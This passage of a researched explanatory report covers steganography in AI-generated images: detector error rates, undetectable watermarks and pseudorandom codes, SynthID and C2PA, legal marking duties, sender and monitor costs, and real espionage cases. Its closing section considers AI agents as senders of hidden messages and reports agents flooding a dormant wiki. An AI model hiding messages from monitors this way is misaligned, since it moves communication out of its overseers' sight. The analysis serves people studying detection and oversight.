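The same 1% false-alarm rate would matter much less in a targeted investigation. If police seized 1,000 pictures from a suspect and 100 of them carried messages, the detector would produce 90 true alerts and 9 false ones. The company in the earlier example checks 2,000 outgoing images a day and would get about 20 false alerts, which a small security team could follow up.

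Monitors can also compare accounts instead of judging each file separately. Wu describes methods that measure how similar the accounts' pictures are and pick out the account that differs most. These methods don't need a training set, which avoids the errors caused by training on the wrong cameras. But some account will always differ most, even if none contains hidden messages, perhaps because its owner has a rare phone or has just started using a new image generator. Wu says the existing methods work well against older hiding techniques that do not adapt to a picture's content, and that the problem needs further study.

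### Searches for hidden messages online

Provos and Honeyman carried out the best-known search in 2001, after news reports claimed that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. They downloaded two million JPEGs from eBay and ran their detector on them. They also built a system to check suspicious files by trying likely passwords, but found no hidden messages.

LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* describes a follow-up search of a million images from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. The detector flagged about 20,000 of them, and the searchers tried 1.8 million words and phrases as passwords on the files that seemed to come from two of the hiding programs. Most of the flagged images were probably false alarms. The detector had raised none on the photographs from the single camera, but Usenet's pictures came from many sources.

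The search of two million eBay pictures found no hidden messages, but it could have missed some. If it would have caught every message, finding none would put their share below about 1.5 per million, with 95% confidence. But the detector recognised messages from only three programs and missed up to 60% of those in the calibration test, and guessing passwords works only if the sender chose a common one. If detection and password guessing together would have caught one message in ten, the limit rises to 15 per million. At the assumed rate of one in a million, the pictures would have contained only about two messages, which such a search could easily miss.

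Other figures from the period are less reliable. *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall* (Wayner, 2002), a mailing-list post, reproduces a discussion of claims by Chet Hosmer, who also studied pictures on eBay. It quotes one figure that 0.6% of pictures might contain something, and another that one file in every 15 to 20 million holds what Hosmer's team believed was a real message. The figures differ by a factor of about 100,000, and participants in the discussion complained that nobody had produced any examples.

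In 2019, *StegoAppDB* reported that its authors knew of no published study of how many people use steganography, and of no software for finding hidden messages in pictures from a suspect's phone. The eBay and Usenet searches were done two decades before AI image generators became popular and covered only messages hidden by altering existing JPEGs, so they provide no estimate of how many generated pictures carry messages today.

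## Do watermarks reveal hidden messages or make room for them?

Google's software has added watermarks, a kind of hidden signal, to more than 180 billion images and videos, but nobody knows how many generated pictures carry secret messages. Watermarks could help monitors by showing which company's tools made a picture. They could also help senders, because a hidden message may be harder to notice, or easier to explain away, when most pictures contain a hidden signal.

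### One secrecy condition

A company can add a watermark to a finished picture, or build it into the random choices the model makes while generating the picture. Researchers call the second kind *undetectable* if nobody without the key can feasibly tell watermarked output from the model's ordinary output, even after requesting as many outputs as they like. Hopper and colleagues defined almost exactly the same test for steganography, except that their monitor has to work out whether a sealed box hides messages or returns ordinary covers. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, call undetectability "identical to steganographic secrecy".

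The simplest watermark carries no information beyond its own presence, but its maker may also want it to record a date or the model version. If the watermark can carry many bits, the maker could instead use them to send a message to someone who has the key. An undetectable watermark with room for many bits therefore implies a working method of steganography, as Alrabiah and colleagues point out. The method is robust, because the message survives some editing, and stateless, which means that the sender and recipient don't need to keep matching records of what they have already sent.

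Some steganographic methods would not work as watermarks. Meteor and the text scheme it improved on require the recipient to know the whole prompt and to receive the text unaltered. Two people can arrange that in advance, but someone who checks a file they found online usually has neither the prompt nor the unaltered text.

An undetectable watermark is hidden only from observers with limited computing power. Someone who could try every key would find the watermark, because the same key marks every output. A company could avoid this by using a new key for each picture, but it would then have to try billions of keys on every file it checked.

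Testing many outputs together can also expose a watermark that no single picture reveals. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) show this with Gaussian Shading, an earlier watermark, in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. Its designers proved that a single watermarked picture has the same distribution as an ordinary one, but the key confines all the pictures to the same part of the model's range. When Gunn and colleagues asked for pictures of a rose breaking through a cube of ice, the flower appeared in the same place every time.

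The equivalence with steganography helps people who control both the generator and the key. Someone prompting a company's app controls neither, so an undetectable watermark on the company's pictures wouldn't give them a secret channel. People who run a model on their own computers could use the same published mathematics, but they already had the steganographic schemes described earlier.

### Codes that look random

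In the earlier coin example, a sender wrote each hidden bit four times, and a monitor could notice that the number of heads was always a multiple of four. Repetition is the simplest kind of error correction. More efficient kinds also leave patterns, because they add structure that the recipient can check. Encryption, by contrast, removes all visible structure. An undetectable watermark has to correct errors without leaving visible structure. It needs error correction even when nobody has altered the picture, because a detector can only estimate the random numbers used to generate it.

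Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced a tool for this. A *pseudorandom code* uses a key to turn a message into a longer string of bits, called a codeword, and has to meet three conditions:

- Robustness: someone with the key can recover the message after a limited amount of damage to the codeword.
- Soundness: a string that has nothing to do with the key almost never decodes to a message.
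- Pseudorandomness: without the key, no feasible test can tell codewords from fresh random strings, however many of them the tester requests.

If a generator uses codewords in place of some of its random numbers, its output inherits the pseudorandomness, and the watermark inherits the robustness.

Alrabiah and colleagues argue that any watermark that is both robust and undetectable must contain a pseudorandom code. Suppose a company puts one on a language model, and a user asks the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". Each answer must look random to anyone without the key, or the watermark would be detectable. The company's detector must still recognise the answer after someone changes a few of the words, and must ignore sequences that the model didn't write. These are the three conditions for a pseudorandom code, so the model has become an encoder for one.

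No code can be detected after an attacker changes half the bits at random, because the result is pure noise. Recovering a message is harder than detecting a mark, and its limit is a quarter of the bits. Two random-looking codewords for different messages disagree in about half their positions. An attacker who changes half of those positions, a quarter of the total, produces a string midway between the two, and the recipient can't tell which codeword it came from. Alrabiah and colleagues proved that codes of Christ and Gunn's type can come as close as one likes to both limits, even if the attacker has studied many other codewords first.

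The proofs depend on unproved assumptions, mainly that a well-studied problem about noisy equations is hard to solve. Christ and Gunn corrected their paper after a reviewer pointed out that a second assumption was false in the form they had used. They changed a parameter, and the results still held. A more lasting weakness is that every known pseudorandom code is open to an attack that is slow but much faster than trying every key. The codes must therefore be far longer than an ordinary cipher's key to give the same protection.

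Christ and Gunn also used their codes to build a stateless steganographic scheme with provable security and some tolerance of errors, which they say nobody had managed since Hopper and colleagues formalised the subject in 2002. In watermarking, undetectability mostly serves to protect quality, because if no feasible test can distinguish marked output from unmarked output, no feasible measure of quality can show a decline. Christ and Gunn call undetectability "imperative for steganography" but less clearly necessary for watermarks, whose users might accept a noticeable change as long as the output stayed good.

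### 512 bits in a picture

Gunn and colleagues built an image watermark from these codes and tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with pictures 512 pixels wide. It could carry a message of 512 bits (64 bytes) that could survive many attempts to remove the watermark. In an unaltered picture, it could carry about 2,500 bits (a little over 300 bytes), similar to the 261 bytes that Bauer and colleagues' steganographic scheme delivered on average.

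Detecting the mark was easier than reading a message from it. When set to flag at most 1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found the mark in every undamaged picture and in 94% of pictures visibly blurred by JPEG compression at quality 20.

Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures to find the watermark without the key. The network eventually memorised them all but did no better than guessing on new ones, though it learned to recognise every other watermark in the comparison. As with the classifiers that Bauer and colleagues tried, this failure doesn't show that there was nothing to find. The code's hidden structure consists of many small checks, each linking a few positions in the codeword. Most of the experiments used checks that link very few positions, because these survive damage better, but they are also easier to find and the security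 proof doesn't cover them. The researchers estimate that a search of very roughly 270 million steps would reveal the watermark. They consider it undetectable enough for ordinary watermarking, but warn against using it in its current form for applications such as steganography, where undetectability is critical.

Later work supports the warning. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the code behind this watermark and a related one for text, and concluded that attacks undermine its claimed guarantees at every practical setting. The image version had less than 46 bits of security, meaning an attack takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) operations. A computer performing a billion operations a second would finish in under a day. Each extra bit doubles the work, and modern ciphers usually aim for 128 bits.

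Wang and colleagues propose defences, but say that watermarks based on these codes would still fall short of 128 bits. In the text version, even the intended detector could not find the mark at reasonable text quality, because the model's choices contained too little entropy.

The attacks concern versions in which anyone can add the watermark with a public key, but only the holder of a second key can read it. A monitor without a public key has less information, so the 46-bit figure may not apply to two people who share a secret. The attacks also don't refute the theorems, which describe what happens as the codes grow longer. But the watermark's inventors don't offer the guarantee that a sender would need to rely on it for secrecy.

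### SynthID and signed metadata

Google designed SynthID mainly to identify AI-generated pictures, with much less emphasis on secrecy. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, one that makes small changes to a finished picture and one that looks for those changes. Neither depends on which model made the picture, so Google can use one system for all its present and future generators.

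The designers wanted a watermark that people can't see and that survives everyday editing, carries some data, resists removal and forgery, and adds little delay. These aims conflict, since a stronger signal is easier to recognise but also easier to see. To judge visibility, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team usually aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of chance. They tested durability with 30 kinds of ordinary edit, including small rotations, photo filters and overlaid text.

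A mark that people can't see may still be easy for software to find. Gunn and colleagues observe that a watermark added after generation can't be undetectable in the cryptographic sense without further assumptions, because anyone with the original picture can tell it has been changed. Google doesn't need its watermark to be undetectable, since it announced the watermark publicly and opened a website where anyone can check for it.

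The version that Google offers to partners puts 136 bits, or 17 bytes, into a picture 512 pixels wide. Gowal and colleagues say this payload can distinguish between models, or between customers who share the system. In their benchmark, each detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a platform that scanned a million unmarked photographs would wrongly label about a thousand. This rate was a test condition and doesn't establish how often Google's public checker is wrong. Gowal and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on real examples and allowing the detector to give no verdict in doubtful cases.

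OpenAI announced SynthID watermarks for its images on 19 May 2026 in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*. It added them to supported audio on 31 July, and said on 5 October that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU.

OpenAI also attaches *provenance metadata*, signed information about how a file was made. It follows the C2PA standard, named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The metadata can describe a picture's origin and editing in more detail than a watermark can, and the signature lets software verify who supplied the information. But the metadata is stored alongside the picture's content, so an upload, a change of format or a screenshot can remove it. The watermark survives more often because it is in the pixels. OpenAI therefore uses both, and draws no conclusion when it finds neither.

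### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026.

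The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave older systems the extra time. Providers don't have to label content from before 2 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*. A voluntary code with practical steps for complying came out in June with the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

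The law requires providers to disclose AI origin, so a provider can comply fully while some of its users hide messages in correctly marked files. It also gives providers little reason to choose a watermark that only they can detect, unless they offer the public a way to check for it. For someone monitoring a channel, the law's main effect may be to make marked pictures more common, which changes what counts as normal there.

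### What a mark can tell an investigator

A genuine mark shows that a particular company's tools produced or edited a file, but not that the file contains no hidden message. If someone hides a message in a picture marked with SynthID, the mark may well survive, because Google built it to withstand small changes. A public checker would then correctly report the picture's origin but miss the message.

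A watermark makes generative steganography less likely, because that method usually requires control over the model's random choices, and online services normally keep that control. A picture with a genuine mark from ChatGPT therefore probably didn't start from random numbers its user chose. This is an inference from how the services work, and nobody appears to have measured how often marked pictures carry messages of any kind. A forger could also add a mark to a picture the service never made. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as one of the two main threats to a watermark, along with removal.

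A mark could be more useful as a lead. An investigator who already suspects someone can use it to identify the provider, which may have records of the account, the prompt and the time. If the provider also kept the original picture, the investigator could compare it with the one the suspect posted. Steganalysis is difficult largely because the monitor doesn't have the original. With it, the investigator has the much easier task of checking whether compression and resizing explain all the differences.

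Providers may not keep the original pictures needed for this comparison. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact *fingerprint* of each generated picture, so that Google could recognise the picture later, and deleting the fingerprints after a certain time. A fingerprint can confirm that a company made a picture, but contains too little detail to reveal small changes. Some providers might be able to recreate the original if they kept the prompt and the random numbers and still had the same version of the model. Google's watermark would not prevent this, since its designers recommend that the same prompt and random numbers always produce the same marked picture. No published investigation seems to have caught a hidden message this way.

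### Could other signals pass as watermarks?

If most pictures contain a hidden signal, finding one is no longer suspicious in itself. Suppose a detector flags 90% of pictures that carry hidden messages and 1% of ordinary pictures. An alert then multiplies the odds of a hidden message by 90. If a new watermark causes the detector to flag 60% of ordinary pictures, the same alert multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and is hardly worth investigating.

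This confusion lasts only until the monitor learns what the watermark looks like. Le and colleagues' two-step classifier overcame it by first separating out the watermarked pictures. A large platform can also check a file for the expected SynthID mark, then compare the file with other marked pictures. It isn't yet clear how much SynthID interferes with current detectors.

A widespread watermark can make hiding messages harder. The watermark becomes part of the cover distribution, so pictures that perfectly match a model's raw output no longer match what people on the channel post. The coupling theorem still holds, but for the raw output rather than for the pictures people post.

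Undetectable watermarks could give a suspected sender of hidden messages a better excuse. If a monitor found a pattern in the estimated random numbers behind a picture, the sender might say that the software had put a watermark there. The company behind the software could check that claim with its key. The claim would be harder to refute if people commonly ran downloaded models that each added a watermark with a private key, but there is little sign of this so far.

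### Unmarked pictures and detectors of AI origin

Many downloadable models produce pictures without a watermark, and the sender of a generated stego object will often use such a model. Whether the missing watermark attracts attention depends on the channel. Among photographs, it is normal. On a forum where 95% of AI pictures have watermarks, an AI picture from a sender who never uses them would be 20 times as likely to be unmarked as one from an innocent member. If only half of the forum's AI pictures have watermarks, the ratio falls to 2. Nobody has published these shares for real forums, and they probably vary widely, because people who like AI art often run their own models.

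The monitor must also know that the unmarked picture came from an AI model. This requires a detector, such as Deezer's for music or LOTA for images, that looks for traces generators leave unintentionally. Such detectors don't need the generator's maker to cooperate, but Gowal and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks and expect detection to become harder as generated pictures improve. Even a correct result usually doesn't identify the picture's exact source.

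Small error rates matter here too. If a platform held 950,000 photographs and 50,000 AI-generated pictures, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the photographs would add 9,500 of them to the monitor's list of unmarked AI pictures. If 5,000 of the AI pictures had no watermark and the detector found them all, about two thirds of the list would still be photographs.

The available checks answer different questions:

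| Check | What a correct positive result shows | What could explain a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | The signer supplied this account of the file's origin | A website or a screenshot removed the metadata |
| SynthID | A participating company's tools made or edited the file | The file came from elsewhere, or damage destroyed the mark |
| Detector of AI origin | An AI model probably made the file | A camera made it, or the detector doesn't know the generator |
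| Steganalysis | The file probably carries a hidden message | There is no message, or the method leaves no trace that the detector can find |

A public checker may also cover only one company. OpenAI's checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but checks only for signals from OpenAI's tools. A monitor who used it alone would get the same negative result for a photograph as for a picture from almost any downloadable model.

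### Marks that identify users

SynthID's partner version has room for 136 bits, and 33 are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Gunn and colleagues list user IDs among the things their watermark could hold. A company that embedded these IDs could trace an anonymous post back to an account, which would help an investigator find a spy but also help a government find a dissident. The watermark would in effect be a hidden message about the user, and if it were undetectable, the user could not find it.

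Even a watermark without a user ID can reveal information about a person. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who can check for watermarks could scan a person's public posts and learn which topics they use AI for. That information could help a scammer choose a target. If a company gave its compliance team a detector for published reports, the team could also run it on employees' private drafts.

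Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the detection key only to large platforms such as Meta and X, which could filter disinformation without interfering in users' personal affairs. That would stop strangers from checking for watermarks, but the platforms could still profile their users. Huang and colleagues propose keys that work only on certain subjects. The generator assigns each output a label, such as its topic, and someone with a key for medical content can't tell a watermarked legal document from an unmarked one. The scheme doesn't prevent misuse within a key's permitted subjects, so someone with the medical key could still find out which people use AI to write about their illnesses.

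## Has hiding become cheaper, and for whom?

The sender of a hidden message needs a picture, a key shared only with the recipient, software that nobody else finds, and a believable reason to post. The sender also risks punishment, and a user ID in a watermark would increase that risk. AI image generators supply the picture and, on some channels, the reason to post. They do little to help the sender share the key, hide the software or avoid punishment.

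### The price of a picture

Google charges 3.36 cents for a picture 1,024 pixels wide from Nano Banana 2.1, one of its current image models, and half that for pictures ordered in batches. OpenAI charges the same underlying rate for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, $30 per million tokens of image output. OpenAI says pictures from an earlier model, gpt-image-1, cost roughly 2 to 19 cents each, depending on quality.

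Generative steganography usually requires the sender to run a downloaded model instead, which costs even less if they already own a suitable computer. If a graphics card draws 400 watts and takes ten seconds per picture, each picture uses about 0.02 cents of electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Google's price is therefore a high estimate of what this sender pays.

For a short message, generating the pictures was never the main expense. The compressed 300-word message in the *Assemblage* example took six pictures, which would cost 20 cents in total at Google's price and would have cost $1.14 even at 19 cents each. If preparing and posting them takes ten minutes, and the sender's time is worth $30 an hour, the labour costs $5. Before image generators existed, a sender could take a photograph for nothing.

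Hiding a given amount of data can cost more with AI pictures than with an altered photograph. Böhme estimated in 2010 that an altered three-megabyte photograph could safely hold at most 30 kilobytes. Bauer and colleagues achieved 261 bytes per generated picture, so the same data would take 115 pictures and cost $3.86. The generated pictures come with a proof of security that the photograph lacks, but an account posting 115 pictures is far more conspicuous than one posting a single photograph.

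Synthetic speech costs much less to generate than video. Google charges about 0.7 cents for 30 seconds of speech from Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and about $1 for ten seconds of video. The speech price will double in January 2027.

### The sender's other costs

Live Science's *Russian Spies Hid Secret Codes in Online Photos* quotes an expert, Malkin, who says that hiding even a small message in a picture requires a large file and that each one takes time to assemble. AI generators don't remove either problem.

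AI-generated media doesn't help two people agree on a key. Friends in the same city can do that in person, but a source and a journalist in different countries may have no safe way to do it. Public-key steganography could in theory remove the need for a secret meeting, though they would still have to agree on a method and a place to post.

Software is a risk for both the sender and the recipient, since both need it. In the University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, Schroeder de Witt warns that someone may detect a steganography app on the user's phone. AI may reduce this risk a little because image generators are now common on computers, but a program that extracts messages from the generated images is still unusual.

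AI-generated media probably saves the sender the most effort by making it easier to behave normally. On a forum for AI art, the sender no longer has to explain why they are posting computer-generated pictures. But keeping up a normal routine still takes effort. Account A, in the earlier example, posted an AI picture every day for a year. At Google's price, those pictures would cost about $12, but choosing and posting them for five minutes a day would take about 30 hours.

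The possible punishment can outweigh every other cost. Suppose a sender would pay $200,000 to avoid two years in prison. The expected penalty, $200,000 times the chance of getting caught, exceeds the 3.36-cent price of a picture unless that chance is below about one in 6 million per picture. A perfect match with a model's output removes one way of getting caught but doesn't reduce the punishment.

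### What the monitor pays

Google charges 0.11 cents to feed a picture into its Gemini 3 Pro Image model, which is a rough guide to the cost of scanning a picture with a large neural network. A purpose-built detector would be smaller and probably much cheaper to run.

At these prices, a monitor could scan about 30 pictures for the cost of generating one. But the sender pays only for their own pictures, while the monitor has to scan everyone's. If one picture in a million hides a message, the monitor spends $1,100 on computing for each such picture, and may still miss it. A detector that cost a hundredth as much to run would reduce this to $11, still more than 300 times the price of the picture.

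People make 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools. Scanning that many would cost about $3.3 million a week at the same rate. Testing latents would cost much more, because the monitor would have to run an image model backwards on each picture, which takes roughly as much computing as generating it. Even at Google's batch price, that would come to $50 million a week, and the monitor would have to repeat the work for every model the sender might have used.

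Human review costs more than scanning. The false alarms in the earlier example would occupy 12,500 full-time reviewers. If each cost $1,000 a week, the bill would be $12.5 million, nearly four times the cost of scanning. Anyone who relies on a fixed detector also has to keep updating it. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* notes that hiding schemes change quickly and that their designers can tune them against known detectors.

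A company that checks 2,000 outgoing pictures a day would spend only $2.20 a day on scanning, and its security team might take an hour to review the 20 or so false alerts. But those alerts would add up to about 5,000 in a working year, and questioning an employee over each one would do a great deal of harm to innocent people.

Wrongly accused people bear most of the harm from false alarms. They may lose an account or a job, or their freedom in a country that punishes secret communication. A monitor that counts only its own expenses ignores these losses, so it will tolerate too many false alarms.

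### When encryption is enough

For most people who want privacy, an encrypted messaging app is easier than hiding messages in AI-generated media. The app encrypts what they write, manages the keys, and can send a long video as easily as a sentence. Where such apps are legal and common, using one is almost no evidence that someone has a secret. Suppose everyone with a secret uses one. If 80% of all adults in the country also do, seeing someone use it multiplies the chance that they have a secret by only 1.25. If only one adult in 1,000 does, it multiplies that chance by 1,000.

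So hiding adds little where everyone encrypts and a lot where hardly anyone does. The setting can be as small as one office, where encryption may seem very odd even in a country that accepts it, as the General Electric case below shows.

Even where encryption is common, hiding a message can conceal who is talking to whom. A picture on a public website has many viewers, and only one of them needs the key. This secrecy matters to spies and their sources, but most people don't mind if others know who they text.

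### Journalists, aid workers and criminals

In 2023, the University of Oxford said the method developed by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues could help dissidents, investigative journalists and humanitarian aid workers. Schroeder de Witt says it could be valuable in countries "where the act of encryption is illegal". The researchers applied for a patent and said they would license the method free of charge for responsible non-commercial use, including humanitarian use, and for security audits by trusted outsiders.

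This is a reasonable case for people who need to send a short text and whose phones nobody searches. It is weaker for an aid worker who passes through checkpoints, because a soldier who finds the app has reason for suspicion even without finding the message. It is also weaker for large files. Six pictures can carry a 300-word account of an attack, but a one-megabyte photograph of the damage would take about 3,800 at Bauer and colleagues' rate. The announcement describes what such people might do with the method but gives no example of anyone who has used it.

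The same properties appeal to people with worse aims. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization* argues that as network defences improve, attackers hide malicious code, commands and stolen data in ordinary-looking files to get past them. A detector that examines pictures can't tell a journalist evading a censor from a thief evading an employer. The licence wouldn't separate them either, because criminals don't apply for one.

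Pictures cost a foreign intelligence service and a dissident the same. But the service can train its agents, give them private software and set up keys before they leave. A dissident usually has to do all of this alone, and faces a state that can search homes and phones at will. If AI media only make it easier to find a plausible cover, the people with the most support still have the easiest time with everything else that hiding a message requires.

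### The Russian agents

In June 2010, the United States charged the 11 alleged members of the Russian spy ring that Filler mentions. All of them faced a charge of conspiring to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States*. Nine also faced a money-laundering charge that carries up to 20 years. *Sealed Complaint*, the main complaint, sworn by FBI agent Ricci (2010), cites only the laws on conspiracy and money laundering, and hiding messages wasn't a separate charge.

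According to the main complaint, quoted in The Register's *Russian spy ring bust uncovers tech toolkit* (2010), Russia's foreign intelligence service had given the agents a steganography program that was not on sale to the public. They used it to read text files hidden in pictures they downloaded from websites. A search in New Jersey led the FBI to more than 100 such messages.

The FBI learned around 2000, though not by examining pictures, that several sets of Russian spies were living in the country as Americans, according to CBS News' *Russian spies living among us*. Five years later it began secretly searching their homes and copying their disks, which is how it got the program. In one home, Gizmodo reports, agents also found a piece of paper with the 27-character password. Investigators could then run the program on the pictures, which the complaint calls "wholly unremarkable to the naked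 eye".

A password of 27 random characters would take longer than the age of the universe to guess, but it is also hard to memorise. The agents' password was written on a scrap of paper, which defeated their handlers' strong encryption.

Software support was expensive too. One agent's laptop kept freezing before the program finished. According to The Register, another agent, known as Richard Murphy, was told to buy a small laptop with cash and take it to Moscow. He returned with an apparently modified or different machine and gave it to the agent whose laptop kept freezing. If the trip cost $1,000, that would now buy about 30,000 AI-generated pictures.

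Two of the defendants used a different covert channel, which also failed for reasons unrelated to its technology. *Sealed Complaint*, by a second FBI agent (Kachhia-Patel, 2010), describes how Anna Chapman's laptop and a Russian official's formed a private wireless network when the two were near each other in Manhattan, so Chapman and the official never had to meet or speak. But the FBI was already following Chapman, and on about ten Wednesdays in six months its agents saw the official close by. Using a commercially available tool, they detected the two computers joining the same network.

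On one of those occasions the official seems to have noticed the surveillance and gone back to his office. In June, an undercover FBI agent posing as a Russian consular employee asked Chapman how things were going. "Everything is cool apart from connection," she replied, and handed over her laptop for repair.

Today's AI image generators didn't exist then, and they would hardly have helped. Hiding a message undetectably in a picture protects it from someone who has only the picture, but the FBI had the program, the password and copies of the disks.

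### The General Electric engineer

Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, and was building up two companies in China that worked on the same technology. The judge who wrote the appeal court's opinion, Nardini (2024), in *United States v. Zheng*, describes three emails that Zheng sent from his GE account to his personal one:

| Date | What the picture showed | What Zheng had hidden in it |
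|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Bamboo shoots | Three encrypted files with drawings of gas-turbine blades |
| October 2017 | Something mechanical (two pictures) | Encrypted designs for combustion-chamber parts |
| July 2018 | A sunrise, with the subject line "nice view" | 40 encrypted files on carbon seals |

GE apparently noticed nothing wrong with the 2017 emails when Zheng sent them. That November, FBI agents in Cincinnati working on an unrelated case learned that Zheng had given a talk on turbines at a Chinese university, and the bureau told GE. The company's head of cyber security then found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's work computer. He had never seen a GE employee encrypt files on a company machine.

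GE secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he used the encryption program. About three weeks later, it captured him encrypting the 40 files and hiding them in the sunrise photo. GE also recovered his password by monitoring the computer, according to E&E News' *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?*.

The hiding itself worked. Code and Dagger's *Engineer Allegedly Hid Stolen Files in Sunset Photo* quotes the criminal complaint as conceding that routine email monitoring would have revealed only a photograph. But the complaint also says that encryption and steganography "serve no apparent purpose but for concealing his activities from his employer". Zheng encrypted the files as a precaution, but this drew attention because nobody else in the office did so.

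Zheng seems to have adapted his methods to the channel. GE had banned USB drives, and he hid files in pictures to get them out of the company, where an encrypted attachment might have stood out. Encryption was enough once the files were in a personal mailbox. According to Crowell & Moring's *Two Men Indicted for Alleged Theft of GE Trade Secrets for Turbine*, the indictment alleges that he sent encrypted files from his personal account under dull names such as "test-zip.zip".

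AI media played no part in this case either. The sunrise picture came from Zheng's own iPhone, cost nothing, and took him less than ten minutes to prepare and send. Generative steganography would have been worse for his purpose. If each of the 40 files was only 100 kilobytes, they would have filled more than 15,000 pictures at Bauer and colleagues' rate. He could have afforded those pictures, which would cost about $515 today, but GE would surely have noticed him emailing himself so many.

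A jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former GE Engineer and Chinese Businessman Charged with Economic Espionage and Theft*). The judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a $7,500 fine and a year of supervised release (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*).

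Court records include only people who got caught, so these two cases don't show that investigators always catch people who hide messages. If detectors rarely find hidden messages, nearly every known case will have started with a tip, a search or an informant, and senders who weren't exposed in one of those ways will be missing from the record. The cases do show that a sender can be caught even when the picture passes inspection.

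### Malware that carries code in pictures

*Stegomalware* is malicious software that hides code, commands or stolen data in ordinary files. For example, a program that has already infected a computer might download a harmless-looking picture and take its next instructions from it. A security filter that checks for known malicious files would treat it as an ordinary picture.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization* says this enables "real attacks", but its introduction describes the threat in general terms and doesn't trace a particular attack or explain how anyone discovered one. The AI pictures in its experiments were made with Pulsar, the scheme by Jois and colleagues, to test a defence, so they are evidence only of what criminals could do.

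When the recipient is a malicious program rather than a person, the attacker can build the key into it, so there is no meeting to arrange and no password to write down. One picture can also serve thousands of infected computers, so its price hardly matters. But defenders who capture the program may get the key and the decoding method, much as the FBI did when it copied the spies' disks.

When malware authors hide data in an AI-generated picture, defenders have no original to compare it with. But reading a message hidden with a diffusion model generally requires running the model. The malware would have to bring a model of several hundred megabytes or more, or find one on the victim's computer, and then use the processor heavily. This is much easier to notice than a small program that reads data from an altered picture. An attacker can avoid the problem by altering a finished AI picture instead,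 but that has little advantage over altering a photograph.

### Have AI media increased covert use?

Claims about secret messages in pictures have often gone unverified. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, journalists repeated rumours that al-Qaida was hiding messages in pornography. Gizmodo and Live Science both say nobody ever confirmed them. When the Russian agents' arrests became public, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the press had carried "unverifiable statements" of this kind for years. In *A real case of malicious steganography in the wild?*, Bellovin (2010) wrote only that there might now be a real incident.

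The newer claim is that AI media have made hidden messages more common. The University of Oxford's announcement says steganography "may become more widespread" because AI-generated content will no longer arouse suspicion. That forecast was sensible, but it isn't evidence that the increase has happened. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization* goes further, saying that cybercriminals are using steganography more often, but its introduction gives no count. The figure it gives, an estimated $6 trillion a year in damage by 2021, is for all cybercrime.

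No measurement appears to support the claim that AI media have already increased covert use. The documented human cases don't support it either, because Zheng sent the last picture in those cases in 2018, before AI image generators were in common use. Any increase so far may be modest, because the picture is probably a small part of the cost of a hidden message. If a message takes $5 of someone's time, reducing the price of its picture from 19 cents to 3 lowers the total by about 3%. A larger effect would have to come from people who already had the key, the software and a reason to hide, and lacked only a picture that nobody would question.

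Police could learn more from the devices they already seize than from scanning more pictures, because detectors miss the best hiding methods. They could record what share of these devices contain steganography software each year and see whether it is rising, without having to detect any hidden messages. A rise could be misleading, though, because investigators who start looking for the software will find more of it even if its use stays the same.

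## What changes when the sender is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or an image generator. When a person hides a message in a picture, their time usually costs more than the picture, and using an agent removes most of that cost. Sending pictures may also look normal for an agent, since making them can be part of its job. OpenAI offers its image models in Codex, its coding agent, and promotes one of them to developers for uses that include "high-volume generation". An agent that illustrates a shop's catalogue might send thousands of pictures a day to other agents and services.

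Agents can post in bulk. In 2026, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those posts were text, but the same number of pictures would cost about $570 at Google's price and could hold 4.4 megabytes at Bauer and colleagues' rate. However, people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, so 17,000 posts of any kind would have stood out.

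Agents also leave more records than people do. A company that runs an agent can keep every prompt, every file and every request to another service, even if nobody reads them at the time.

### Keys, random numbers and a recipient

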